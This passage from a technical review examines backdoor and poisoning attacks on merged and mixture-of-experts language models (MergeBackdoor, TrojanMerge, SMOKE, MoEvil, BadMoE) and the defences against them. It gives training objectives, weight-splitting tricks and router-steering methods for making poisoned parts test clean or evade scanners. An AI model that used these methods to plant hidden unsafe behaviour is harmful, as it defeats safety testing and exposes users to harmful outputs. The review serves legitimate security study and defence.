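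Retraining the contributed model before merging was less effective. Fine-tuning it on clean instruction data reduced jailbreaking success from 69.8% to 58.3% and changed the success rates of the other attacks by about a point or less. Further passes through the data brought no additional reduction. The other defence was distillation, in which the defender trains the suspect model to imitate a trusted one, here a smaller Llama model. This lowered backdoor success to 59.8% and reduced usefulness by only two points, but the success rates of the other three attacks fell by only about four points. Zhang and colleagues hadn't adapted the attack to either defence.

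Pruning sets selected weights to zero. The defender used examples of each attack to find the weights most responsible for it, and clean data to preserve ordinary performance. The attacks' success rates fell to 45% for prompt injection, 63% for jailbreaking and 37.3% for system prompt extraction, with almost no loss of usefulness. The last reduction is more than half, though Zhang and colleagues describe all three as slight. The method requires the defender to know which attack to look for.

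Comparing task vectors did not reveal the poisoned one. In the jailbreaking test, its average cosine distance from the others was 0.9634, within the range of 0.9625 to 0.9798 for unpoisoned vectors. Sorting all the vectors into two groups gave a silhouette score of 0.0215, where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Unpoisoned task vectors differ so much from one another that a poisoned one doesn't stand out. Cosine distance measures only direction, so this test couldn't have detected an unusually long vector.

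Two scanners also failed to detect the backdoor. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the output that a backdoor produces, gave the real output a score of 0.38, below its detection threshold of 0.85. GenLLMGuard searches for the trigger, but the real trigger wasn't among its top 20 guesses.

A simpler check works against the default versions of the three attacks that have no trigger. Before merging a contributed model, the assembler can test it with known jailbreaks, injected instructions and extraction requests. The model's weakness applies to anyone's prompts, so the assembler sees the same failures an attacker would exploit. A model altered for jailbreaking, for example, will answer requests it should refuse. This testing is much weaker if the harmful behaviour is conditional, because ordinary test prompts may never trigger it.

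## Models that test clean alone and are backdoored once merged

In the attacks described so far, the contributed model misbehaves on its own as well as after merging. The scanners that Zhang and colleagues tried missed RogueMerge's backdoor, but a tester who knew the trigger could have seen it work before any merge. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models that show no backdoor when tested separately but have one once an assembler merges them.

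*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* reported that popular merging methods pass one model's misalignment on to the merged model. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues compare this problem to sewage ruining beer. Checking every model before merging is a reasonable defense against it. That check misses a newer attack, MergeBackdoor, because its models test clean alone and become backdoored only when merged.

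### How a sum can do what its parts cannot

Suppose a trigger works only when a certain weight is at least 0.8 above its value in the base model. Two contributors each raise that weight by 0.5, so neither model responds to the trigger. If someone merges the models by adding both task vectors to the base model with a coefficient of 1, the weight rises by 1.0 and the backdoor works.

The same example fails under plain averaging, which halves each change and makes the total 0.5. An average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so a threshold on a single weight can't explain a backdoor that appears when someone averages two clean models.

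Interactions between weights can explain why a backdoor appears only after merging. Each layer of a network works on the output of the layer before, so weights in different layers multiply one another's effects. Suppose the response to the trigger is the product of two weights, both 0 in the base model. One contributor raises the first weight to 1, and the other raises the second to 1. The response is 0 in either model alone, because one of the weights is still 0. Averaging the models makes both weights 0.5, so the response is 0.25. If the backdoor activates at a response of 0.2, it works only in the merged model.

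### Training the parts as a pair

Nobody has to find such combinations by hand. At each training step, Wang and colleagues' attacker builds a simulated merge from the current versions of the parts and adds up losses of two kinds. For two parts, this is roughly

$$L = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_1) + L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_2) + L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_{\text{merged}})$$

The clean loss is small when a part gives the correct label to every input, including inputs with the trigger. The backdoor loss is small when the merged model labels ordinary inputs correctly and triggered ones as the target class. Because the merged weights depend on both parts, training to reduce the backdoor loss also changes both parts. The attacker then rebuilds the simulated merge and repeats these steps.

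This attack requires the attacker to control at least two of the merged models, since each has to fit the other. Chen and colleagues describe the attacker as controlling all of them, which is slightly too strong, because Wang and colleagues report that the attack stayed effective when they merged their trained pairs with additional clean models.

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact merging method. The published training program for the smaller models reports results for the plain average of the two parts, so it probably simulates merging by averaging. Wang and colleagues also tested task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. When they varied the settings of these methods, the attack's success rate stayed high wherever the merged model still performed normally. This condition is fair because whoever merges the models would discard a result that had lost its ordinary abilities.

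The experiments use a vision transformer, the text classifier BERT, and two language models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B. The six image datasets include handwritten digits, satellite photographs and road signs, and the six text datasets include film reviews and news articles. The attack success rate was no better than random guessing before merging (about 10% for ten equally common classes) and nearly 100% after. Accuracy on clean inputs was comparable to that of normally trained models, both before and after merging.

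Wang and colleagues also ran existing backdoor detectors on the separate parts, and even those given the most information failed to flag them. This is unsurprising, because the attacker trained each part not to respond to the trigger.

The attack works only if the assembler chooses both parts. If an assembler picked two models at random from the 427 that Ilharco and colleagues found for T5-base, they would pick a particular poisoned model about once in 214 merges, and a particular pair about once in 91,000. Assemblers don't pick at random, and they are more likely to combine two models with complementary skills, but needing a pair is still a serious handicap. BadMerging, by Zhang and colleagues, needs only one contributed model, but the backdoor is fully active in that model before the merge.

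### Two chat models that become unsafe together

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* applies the idea to harmful requests, with no trigger. The attack, TrojanMerge, starts from a weight change that would make the merged model stop refusing. The attacker divides it between two models so that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2) = \Delta_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Giving both models the same unsafe change would satisfy the equation, but each model would then be unsafe on its own. The attacker therefore adds a second change that hides the first and has opposite signs in the two models. In a simplified example, if the unsafe change is (0, 1), the two models could receive (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Averaging cancels the 3s and leaves (0, 1). In the real attack, the attacker chooses changes that keep the affected layers' response to a harmful request in roughly its original direction in each separate model.

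The table shows harmfulness scores in percent on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| First model, altered | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Second model, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Second model, altered | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| Original models merged | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Altered models merged | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

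The jump after merging is large in all three families. The claim that the separate models stay as safe as before holds for Mistral and one of the Llama 3 models. The other Llama 3 model went from answering 1% of harmful requests to answering 23.3%, and both Llama 2 models also became much worse. An assembler who compared these models with the originals would notice the change. General knowledge also suffered. One Mistral model fell from 64.1% to 48.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

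TrojanMerge also depends on merging settings that the attacker can't choose. Where the experiments didn't fix these settings, the researchers searched for the combination with the highest harmfulness score, so the table shows roughly the attacker's best case. The attack had little effect when the combined change was scaled down to 0.4 or less. With Mistral, the score fell from 84.8% to 46.9% when one model's share of the weight rose from 60% to 90%. This may be because the hiding changes no longer cancel when the weights are so uneven. In the simplified example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (2.4, 1).

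*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* proposes a defence that uses safety data to choose how much weight each model gets in the merge. When applied to TrojanMerge's two models, it gave nearly all the weight to one of them. The TrojanMerge paper counts this as a failure of the defence. The defence did not produce a useful merge, but it also avoided combining the two halves of the attack.

Ordinary merging rarely causes such a collapse. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairings of five fine-tuned Llama 2 models, and the merged models answered almost none of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Merging can still cause subtler losses without an attacker. Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues merged two versions of a small Gemma model, one trained to resist jailbreaks and the other to classify how harmful a request is. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks but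 became less accurate at classification.

### SMOKE: a single clean-looking part

SMOKE, by Chen and colleagues, does not need a pair. The attacker publishes one model as a safety specialist without knowing the other models or the merging method. This model refuses harmful requests on its own, even with the trigger, but the merged model should answer them when the trigger is present.

Like RogueMerge, SMOKE simulates merges during training by adding the disturbance that most weakens the attack, but it also trains the unmerged part to refuse everything harmful. This leaves the part in a fragile safe region, and the shift caused by a merge pushes it out. If a merge can move the weights by at most a distance $\rho$, the part must lie within $\rho$ of the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

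Chen and colleagues prove that such a part exists, provided that some merge pushes in an unsafe direction. The proof doesn't show that one part will work with many different partners. A second theorem bounds the average loss over unseen merges, but it assumes that the combined shift is limited in size and low-rank, like a LoRA update. Stronger support comes from experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3.5 9B, where the other models were specialised versions the attacker hadn't seen.

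None of the three poisoned parts answered any of 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger. Once merged with one or two other models by task arithmetic, TIES or DARE, they answered 85.8% to 95.8% of requests with the trigger and at most 17.5% without it. A reply counted as an answer if it contained no standard refusal phrases. GPT-5.4 judged the replies harmful for 71.7% to 85.8% of requests with the trigger.

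Hiding an existing backdoor worked much less well. Chen and colleagues adapted Merge Hijacking to harmful requests, then gave the poisoned model some safety training. The Llama version still answered 48.3% of triggered requests before merging, but only 5% after a three-model merge with task arithmetic.

SMOKE works less well when merging dilutes the backdoored model. When the assembler averaged the task vectors, the attack's success rate was 91.7% with two models, 87.5% with three, 16.7% with four and zero with six. Averaging gives each task vector a coefficient of 0.33 with three models and 0.25 with four, so the common choice of 0.3 lies in the range where the attack stops working. Most of Chen and colleagues' tests used a coefficient of 1, at which the backdoor survived in merges of up to seven models.

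Those large merges also became unsafe without the trigger. The seven-model merge answered 92.5% of ordinary harmful requests, although each model answered fewer than 5% when tested alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models' safety-related changes interfered with one another. All these merges included the SMOKE part, so the experiment doesn't show whether merging seven unpoisoned models would have the same effect.

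The fragility that SMOKE relies on may also make it detectable. Storing the Llama part in 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, made it answer 72.5% of harmful requests without any trigger. Fine-tuning the Qwen part on safety examples activated its backdoor, which then worked on 95.8% of triggered requests, but a short round of instruction training on the Llama part did not activate the backdoor there. An assembler could therefore test an 8-bit copy of a part as well as the original. It is unclear how reliable this check would be, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much safety a model without a backdoor loses when stored in 8-bit numbers.

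Altering the Qwen part before merging also worked in some cases. Pruning a tenth of its weights reduced the later attack's success rate to zero, as did CROW, a defence that trains a model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer. Both were less reliable when Chen and colleagues applied them to the merged model. If the merge had used TIES, more than 80% of triggered requests still succeeded.

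### Testing the merged model

Inspecting the parts is still worthwhile because it would catch many of TrojanMerge's altered models and an openly harmful part such as MoEvil's expert. But MergeBackdoor and SMOKE show that clean results for every part don't guarantee a clean merge, so the assembler has to test the finished model too, as Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both recommend.

SMOKE offers direct evidence that testing the merged model helps. BEAT detects triggered requests by measuring how they change a model's response to a known harmful request. It scored 50% to 57% on the three poisoned parts, where guessing would score 50%, and 94% to 100% on the merged models. ConfGuard, which looks for long runs of tokens that the model produces with near certainty, had a detection score (F1) of zero on the parts and between 78% and 87% on the merged models.

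Both tests included requests that contained the trigger, which an assembler wouldn't normally know. The results are therefore better evidence for running such detectors while the merged model is in use, when an attacker has to send the trigger, than for a one-off check before release. TrojanMerge has no trigger, and an ordinary set of harmful requests would reveal it at once.

Adding a SMOKE part can improve a merged model's score on ordinary safety tests. In a merge of Llama models, it raised the safety score from 73.8% to 83.3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used here without the trigger. Llama merges with the poisoned part did worse on AdvBench, where they answered 8% to 18% of requests without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for clean merges. Someone who tested the merged model only on HarmBench would probably have kept the part.

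Sites that host models can't do this testing for everyone. Ten compatible models can form 1,013 merges of two or more, even if the method and coefficients stay fixed. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes testing even one merged model on all possible inputs as intractable. A site's scan of an uploaded part covers only that part, and whoever merges the parts is usually the first person able to test the combination.

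## MoEvil: one poisoned expert and a router its author never sees

A poisoned expert can do harm only when the assembler's router selects it. MoEvil, which Kim and colleagues presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2025, addresses this problem for an attacker who trains and publishes one expert but never sees the router. The attacker wants the mixture to answer harmful requests from anyone, so the attack has no trigger.

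### What the attacker knows

The attacker fine-tunes a model for a useful task (mathematics by default) and advertises its performance. An assembler downloads it along with three other experts, all of which refuse harmful requests, and trains a router. Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the router's design or how the assembler trains it. They also assume that the attacker never has access to the mixture, unlike the attacker in BadMoE.

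The attacker has limited knowledge but does know that assemblers normally build the experts from the feed-forward parts of the contributed models. The router has to select experts before those parts run, so its input is the same vector that they receive. An ordinary language model has such a vector at each layer, and the attacker can shape it before any router exists.

The attacker also relies on the assembler to train the router on examples of the experts' own tasks. In the experiments, the router was trained on samples from the experts' datasets, plus some general instructions. This favours the attacker, who worked out what a typical mathematics answer looks like from the same dataset the assembler used. Kim and colleagues didn't test a router trained on different mathematics data.

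### Dilution, selection and single tokens

Even when the router selects the poisoned expert, a safe expert usually supplies the rest of the layer's output. Suppose the safe expert scores refusing 3 points above answering, and the poisoned one scores answering 2 points above refusing. An equal mix of the two scores refusing half a point higher, so the model refuses. If the attacker raises the poisoned expert's margin to 5 points, the same mix scores answering one point higher, and the model answers. This is only a rough picture, because real mixtures combine vectors inside each layer, but it shows why an expert that answers harmful requests on its own may not make the whole model answer them.

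To strengthen the preference for harmful answers, Kim and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers normally use to make models safer. DPO takes two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Here they mark the harmful answer as preferred over the refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers has no term for making refusals less likely.

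A strong preference for harmful answers has no effect if the router sends harmful requests to other experts. The router scores each expert by multiplying that expert's row of the router's matrix by the token's vector. Training on mathematics adjusts the mathematics expert's row so that vectors in mathematical answers score highly. The attacker can't change this row, but the vectors in a harmful answer will also score highly if they point in nearly the same direction as those in a mathematical answer.

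In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, mathematical answers have the vector (1, 0) and harmful ones have (0, 1). After training, the router's rows are (2, 0) for the mathematics expert, (0.5, 1.5) for code, (0, 1) for reasoning and (0, 0.5) for biology. A harmful token scores 0, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 in that order, so a top-2 router selects code and reasoning. If the attacker's training moves the harmful vector to (0.8, 0.6), the scores become 1.6, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.3. The router then selects mathematics and code, and the mathematics expert gets about 0.57 of the weight split between them.

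The example leaves out the shared attention layers and the other experts, which also help to produce the vector that reaches each router in a finished mixture. The resemblance that the attacker built into their own model has to survive these added influences, and only experiments can show whether it does.

The router chooses experts anew for each token, so the attacker also has to decide which tokens to steer. The harmful answers in the attacker's training data averaged about 122 tokens. Averaging the vectors over an answer that long blurs their distinctive features, which makes the average hard to steer. MoEvil therefore concentrates on the first few tokens. A reply that opens by agreeing instead of apologizing usually goes on to answer the request rather than refuse it, whichever experts process the rest.

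The attacker pursues the resemblance with a similarity loss:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = -\sum_{l} \cos\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} h^{t,l}_{\text{harm}},\ \ \frac{1}{|y_\tau|}\sum_{t=0}^{|y_\tau|-1} h^{t,l}_{\tau}\right)$$

Here $h^{t,l}$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward part of layer $l$ at token $t$, either in a harmful answer or in an answer $y_\tau$ to the expert's own task $\tau$, and cos is the cosine similarity. The harmful average covers only the first $k$ tokens of the answer, while the task average covers the whole answer because mathematical notation can appear anywhere in it. The loss is lowest when the two averages point in the same direction at every layer. The attacker minimises this loss together with an ordinary fine-tuning loss on mathematics and harmful answers, so that the expert keeps both abilities.

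Independent evidence supports the focus on opening tokens. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of running fewer experts per token, which operators might do to save time, in nine MoE models. When a prompt told the models not to refuse, this shortcut made three of them significantly more likely to answer harmful requests, by 6.6 to 18.4 percentage points. Running the usual number of experts for only the prompt and the first eight generated tokens brought the change to between −2.1 and +1.3 points. These models had not been poisoned, and the prompt mattered as well as the reply. Still, the experts that process the beginning of an exchange evidently strongly influence whether the model refuses.

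### One poisoned expert in four

Kim and colleagues built one mixture from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Qwen2.5 3B, using versions already trained to refuse harmful requests. Each mixture had experts in mathematics, code, commonsense reasoning and biomedical questions. When assembling the mixtures, they trained the router and left the experts frozen. This is a realistic way to save computation, since Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that freezing the experts had little effect on a mixture's performance. Freezing also means that a poisoned expert enters the mixture unchanged.

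The table shows harmfulness scores on AdvBench from Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text. "Preference training" and "harmful fine-tuning" are two simpler ways to poison the mathematics expert, and neither is designed to influence the router.

| Mathematics expert | Llama, expert alone | Llama, mixture | Qwen, expert alone | Qwen, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 2.50 |
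| Preference training | 96.73 | 0.77 | 98.46 | 6.15 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 96.15 | 51.92 | 98.08 | 35.19 |
| MoEvil | 96.54 | 79.42 | 98.27 | 64.04 |

The three poisoned experts are almost equally harmful on their own, but the harmfulness of the Llama mixtures built with them ranges from 0.77 to 79.42, so an expert's own harmfulness predicts very little about the mixture's. Harmful fine-tuning is a fairer baseline for MoEvil's 79.42 than the clean mixture used in the abstract, which scores 0.58, because harmful fine-tuning made the Llama mixture answer about half of the requests without any attempt to steer the router. MoEvil scores 27.5 points higher than harmful fine-tuning on Llama and about 29 points higher on Qwen.

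Someone assembling the mixture would see little wrong in ordinary tests. The poisoned Llama expert solved 80.1% of school mathematics problems, compared with 80.8% for a clean one. Across the four tasks, the poisoned mixture averaged 96.4% of the clean specialists' scores, slightly more than the clean mixture's 95.7%. On Qwen, the average fell from 97.7% to 95.2%, mainly because the coding score dropped from 70.1% to 63.4%. The simpler poisoning methods also lowered Qwen's coding score.

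The scores depend on an automated judge, which can exaggerate a change. In one comparison by Potraghloo and colleagues, harmful answers rose by 18.4 points according to Llama Guard but by 13.6 according to human annotators. An error of that size would not change the overall result on Llama, but it could make some of the smaller differences between attacks unreliable.

### Other routers and other experts

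Since the attacker doesn't know the router's design, Kim and colleagues tried four. The standard one selects the top two experts and trains with a load-balancing penalty, and another drops the penalty. Sampled top-1 picks one expert at random, with probabilities set by the router's weights, and soft routing runs all four experts. The table gives each mixture's harmfulness under preference training, harmful fine-tuning and MoEvil, in that order.

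| Router | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 0.77 / 51.92 / 79.42 | 6.15 / 35.19 / 64.04 |
| Top-2 without load balancing | 21.92 / 38.27 / 65.00 | 17.50 / 44.04 / 56.54 |
| Sampled top-1 | 25.96 / 3.46 / 32.88 | 35.58 / 6.73 / 85.77 |
| Soft routing | 13.85 / 17.12 / 64.04 | 18.85 / 27.31 / 76.92 |

MoEvil scores highest in all eight settings. Its weakest result is 32.88, with sampled top-1 routing on Llama, only seven points above plain preference training. Kim and colleagues explain that this router learns to choose almost evenly among the experts, which leaves the attacker little to steer. That can't be the whole explanation, because MoEvil got its best result, 85.77, with the same router design on Qwen. The base model evidently matters as much as the router, so a contributor can't predict from success on one base model how the attack will do on another.

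When Kim and colleagues left out one of the three safe experts at a time, MoEvil scored between 69.42 and 82.69. The simpler attacks varied far more, with harmful fine-tuning scoring between 3.65 and 63.85 and preference training between 1.15 and 58.46. For an attacker who won't know which experts the assembler chooses, MoEvil's consistency probably matters more than its higher score in the standard test.

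Adding more safe experts weakens the attack. When a science expert and the original Llama model were added to the mixture, bringing it to six experts, MoEvil's score fell from 79.42 to 54.62. Six is still a small number, and the size of the drop suggests that larger mixtures could weaken the attack considerably further. Kim and colleagues note that each added expert also increases the resources the mixture needs.

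The attack also depends heavily on the poisoned expert's advertised task. The score was 90.38 with the code expert, but 15.38 with the reasoning expert and 4.62 with the biomedical expert. Answers in the reasoning and biomedical datasets are single letters, while mathematics and code answers contain explanations in ordinary sentences, as harmful answers do. Extending the similarity loss to also cover the request raised the two low scores only to 29.42 and 11.15. The claim that one poisoned expert is enough therefore held for only two of the four experts tested.

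The attacker may also need to know more than it first appears, because Kim and colleagues chose some of the attack's settings by their effect on finished mixtures. A real contributor could do this only with a mixture of their own. The researchers acknowledge that choosing settings this way could make MoEvil sensitive to a change of scenario. Scores stayed above 50 across the settings they varied, but they ran those tests on mixtures they had built themselves.

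### Whether the router really favours the poisoned expert

To check the mechanism, Kim and colleagues measured the weight the router gave the poisoned expert on the first few tokens of harmful answers. This weight was much higher than in a clean mixture, especially in the middle layers, though the difference shrank later in the answer. In 11 of the Llama mixture's 28 layers, the weight averaged above 0.33, which they say guarantees that a top-2 router selects the expert.

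An expert with a weight above one third is always among the top two. If it weren't, two other experts would have to weigh at least as much, and the three weights would add up to more than 1, which is the total for all four experts.

This holds for a single token, but the reported weights are averages. If the expert's weight is 0.70 on one token and 0.10 on the next, the average is 0.40, but the router may skip the expert on the second token. The argument also requires weights calculated for all four experts before the router discards two, but the formula Kim and colleagues give for their router calculates them afterwards. The measurements are therefore evidence of a strong shift towards the poisoned expert in those layers, but they don't show that the router chose it every time.

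The comparison with the clean mixture also has a weakness, because the clean mixture answered only three of the 520 requests. Unless Kim and colleagues ran the same harmful answers through both mixtures, the comparison either relies on those three answers or compares the openings of harmful answers with those of refusals, which a router might treat differently anyway.

Better evidence comes from changing the attack and observing the effect on the score. The next table shows the results of applying the similarity loss to different parts of the harmful exchange.

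| Tokens in the similarity loss | Mixture's harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Request only | 55.19 |
| Whole answer | 36.54 |
| Request and whole answer | 24.62 |
| Request and opening of the answer | 70.57 |
| Opening of the answer | 79.42 |

Steering the whole answer did worse than harmful fine-tuning without steering, which scored 51.92, so a badly aimed similarity loss can apparently weaken the attack. The results also fit the explanation that averages over many tokens are hard to steer, since steering the requests, which averaged only 14 tokens, did better than steering complete answers.

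Restricting the loss to the middle layers gave 75.38, nearly the full effect, while restricting it to the lower layers gave 21.15 and to the upper layers 0. Kim and colleagues suggest that the raised weights in the upper layers result from changes in the middle layers. This is plausible, because once the router in one layer selects the poisoned expert, that expert's output becomes part of the input to later routers.

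Removing the preference training lowered the score from 79.42 to 55.19. That version is essentially harmful fine-tuning plus the similarity loss, so steering alone added only about three points to the 51.92 that harmful fine-tuning scored. Preference training alone scored 0.77. The two are effective only together, probably because the router tends to avoid the expert that preference training produces, and the similarity loss corrects this. Steering in the upper layers scored 0, which supports this explanation because that version included preference training and harmful fine-tuning but no useful steering. Kim and colleagues don't report a version without the similarity loss, which would have settled the question.

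They also tested the preference training in a mixture that averaged all experts' outputs instead of selecting among them. The training made almost no difference when the poisoned expert was alone. As they added safe experts, the mixture stayed harmful for longer with the training than without it, as one would expect if the training is meant to withstand dilution.

### A defensive expert built the same way

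An assembler can use the same method to protect the mixture. Kim and colleagues trained the code expert to prefer refusals and made the vectors of those refusals resemble those of its code answers. When the mixture begins to refuse a harmful request, the router should then tend to favour the defensive expert, just as MoEvil makes it favour the poisoned expert when the mixture begins to answer.

The defensive expert reduced the harmfulness score from 79.42 to 29.81 for MoEvil and from 51.92 to 0.58 for harmful fine-tuning, while the mixture's average performance barely changed. A score of 29.81 is still far too high for a public service, and the test favoured the defender, who trained on the same collection of harmful requests as the attacker and used the code expert, which had proved easiest to route towards. If the attacker had contributed that expert, the defender would have needed a different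 one, and Kim and colleagues didn't test how well that would work.

MoEvil also objects that the defence requires detailed knowledge of the attack. That objection is weaker now that the method and code are public. The assembler does not need to know which expert is poisoned, or whether any is, and adding the defensive expert barely reduced performance when all the others were clean.

### Safety training for the router alone

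The assembler could also give the finished mixture safety training. The version that needs the least compute applies preference training only to the router and leaves the experts frozen, as they were when the mixture was built. The router can then learn to avoid a harmful expert but can't repair it. Kim and colleagues tried this with pairs of safer and less safe answers from a public dataset. It worked against one poisoned expert but largely failed against several, which they attribute to the experts being frozen.

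When three of the four experts are poisoned, a top-2 router has to select at least one of them, so some harmful influence is unavoidable. When only two are poisoned, the router could in principle always select the two safe ones. Router-only training worked poorly even in that case, which suggests that the router couldn't easily distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. The attack had made harmful openings look like ordinary task answers, and a router with one row per expert may not be able to filter out the harmful openings without also losing the ordinary answers.

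Even when developers train every part of a model, it can also learn to avoid unsafe experts without those experts being repaired. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, gave MoE models ordinary safety training and then restored the original routing, and most of the improvement disappeared. The models had learned to send harmful requests to experts that were already safe, while the experts responsible for unsafe answers had changed little. New jailbreaks could reach those experts again. Their alternative finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often, retrains them with the routing fixed, and then adjusts the router. They tested it on MoE models without planted experts, so its effect on MoEvil is unknown.

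Kim and colleagues tried updating some of the experts' middle layers together with the router. This greatly reduced harmfulness, even with two or three poisoned experts, but required training 3,512 times as many parameters. They present this as a basic trade-off between safety and efficiency.

The ratio is so large mainly because the router is tiny. In the Llama mixture, it turns a vector of 3,072 numbers into four scores at each of 28 layers, which takes about 344,000 weights. Multiplying by 3,512 gives about 1.2 billion, or roughly an eighth of the mixture's 9.6 billion parameters. Training that many takes much more memory than training the router. This would be a burden for a hobbyist but a modest expense for a company about to offer the mixture to the public. The finding by Liang and colleagues is a better reason for caution, because training the router and the experts together may again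 hide a bad expert instead of repairing it.

An assembler can also filter requests and replies. Llama Guard produced the harmfulness scores in these experiments, so running it on outgoing replies would have caught every reply that counted as harmful. Kim and colleagues recommend combining such filters with safety training, and cite evidence that carefully written jailbreaks get past widely used filters.

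### Testing the expert before using it

MoEvil doesn't hide anything in the contributed model. When tested alone, the poisoned Llama expert answers 96.54% of harmful requests, while the clean Llama experts answer between 0 and 1.35%. An assembler who ran AdvBench on each download, or even tried a dozen of its requests, would notice the harmful answers at once. The same test on the finished mixture would also reveal them.

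Kim and colleagues reply that an assembler who rejects every unsafe model gives up a good deal of useful knowledge. Many capable fine-tuned models come from base models that never had safety training, so they answer harmful requests even though nobody poisoned them. Giving all of them safety training is expensive. Some assemblers will therefore accept unsafe experts and hope that the rest of the mixture compensates.

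The argument describes a real temptation, and the harmful fine-tuning result shows that yielding to it can be dangerous even without a deliberate attack. But the argument doesn't apply to the experiments, because all the clean experts came from models with safety training. The least safe clean expert, Qwen's reasoning expert, scored 7.69. A 10% limit would have excluded every poisoned expert and kept every clean one. MoEvil is thus a threat mainly to assemblers who don't test for safety or who knowingly accept unsafe parts. An expert that behaves safely until it joins a mixture would be harder to stop. SMOKE, by Chen and colleagues, shows that something similar is possible in merged models, but MoEvil doesn't attempt it.

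### Newer mixtures and large MoE models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of MoEvil. Most of MoEvil's researchers have since worked on a defence, *SafeMoE*, which is designed to keep the routing of harmful requests stable during later fine-tuning. *SEAL* (2026) instead puts safety training into shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing.

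Morrison and colleagues' design for mixtures from separate contributors would probably affect a poisoned expert's chance of success. It includes a dedicated safety expert, which raised the mixture's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0, and the router's training sample includes safety data. A poisoned mathematics expert would have to compete with the safety expert for harmful requests, and the router would already have been trained on similar ones. However, the best results came from running all five experts on every token, and in that setting the router couldn't exclude a poisoned expert altogether. Morrison and colleagues did not test the design against an attacker.

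FlexOlmo, by Shi and colleagues, lets contributors train their own rows of the router, so an attacker might not need to imitate mathematics. It also makes recovery easier, because the assembler can remove a contributor's influence by deleting their expert and its router row, without retraining anything.

Even in a mixture of specialists, the router doesn't always send a task to the expert named after it. In the mixture of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, school mathematics problems went mostly to the code expert and the general Llama model, while harder competition problems relied more on the mathematics expert. Without load balancing, the mathematics expert dominated and the code expert was barely used. In the mixture of Kim and colleagues, removing load balancing made the code expert dominant instead. A contributor who makes harmful answers look like mathematics may therefore be directing them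 to someone else's expert.

The results are even harder to apply to large MoE models that one laboratory trains as a whole, without experts from outsiders. These models also differ in structure. The nine that Potraghloo and colleagues studied have 32 to 128 experts in each layer and select between four and eight, so each expert is a far smaller part of the whole than one in four. In an upcycled mixture, the poisoned expert is also the same contributor's work at every layer, whereas in a model trained as a whole, the experts in one layer have no fixed counterparts in the next.

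It is also unclear whether such models have anything like a mathematics expert to imitate. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found that in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small "standing committee" of experts handled common words and reasoning cues in every subject, while technical terms were spread across many other experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found more specialisation, with individual experts devoted to narrow jobs such as legal citations. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) likewise found, for every subject and layer it examined, experts in which that subject was over-represented.

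These findings are compatible if experts specialise in small operations, some of which occur mainly in one subject. MoEvil relies on a broader specialisation, in which the router has learned to associate one contributor's expert with a whole kind of answer. People who assemble upcycled mixtures create that association on purpose. Training a large model from scratch seems to produce it only partially, and an attack that made harmful answers resemble mathematics in such a model would have no single expert to send them to.

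## BadMoE, BadSwitch and a router-only attack: what access to the router adds

MoEvil's attacker can neither see nor change the router, so they have to make harmful answers resemble mathematics. A white-box attacker starts with a complete open-weight MoE model, so they can see and change its router, and can record which experts process which tokens before altering the model. No assembler dilutes the poison or trains a new router afterwards. But victims have to choose the attacker's copy over the original, so the attacker needs to advertise it as unusually good at something.

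### BadMoE: two rarely used experts

*BADMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fact that a mixture uses its experts very unevenly on any one task. The attacker runs ordinary examples of the target task through the model, counts how often each expert in one layer is selected, and picks the two selected least. They then search for a two-token trigger that the existing router sends to those experts, testing candidates on the router itself. Finally, they fine-tune the two experts, along with adapters on the attention layers, on data in which triggered examples have the output the attacker wants. The router and all other experts stay frozen. Because ordinary inputs for the task seldom reach the two altered experts, the changes should do little harm to normal performance.

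Two such experts can still determine a layer's output, because an expert's influence depends on both the weight the router gives it and the size of its output. For example, if a healthy expert with a weight of 0.8 outputs +1 and a poisoned one with a weight of 0.2 outputs −6, the weighted sum is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which has the same sign as the poisoned expert's output.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a layer with two selected experts. They assume that the outputs follow normal distributions and compare the layer's output with the first expert's weighted output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

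$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_y^2} + \frac{(\mu_y - \mu_1)^2}{\sigma_1^2} - 1\right)$$

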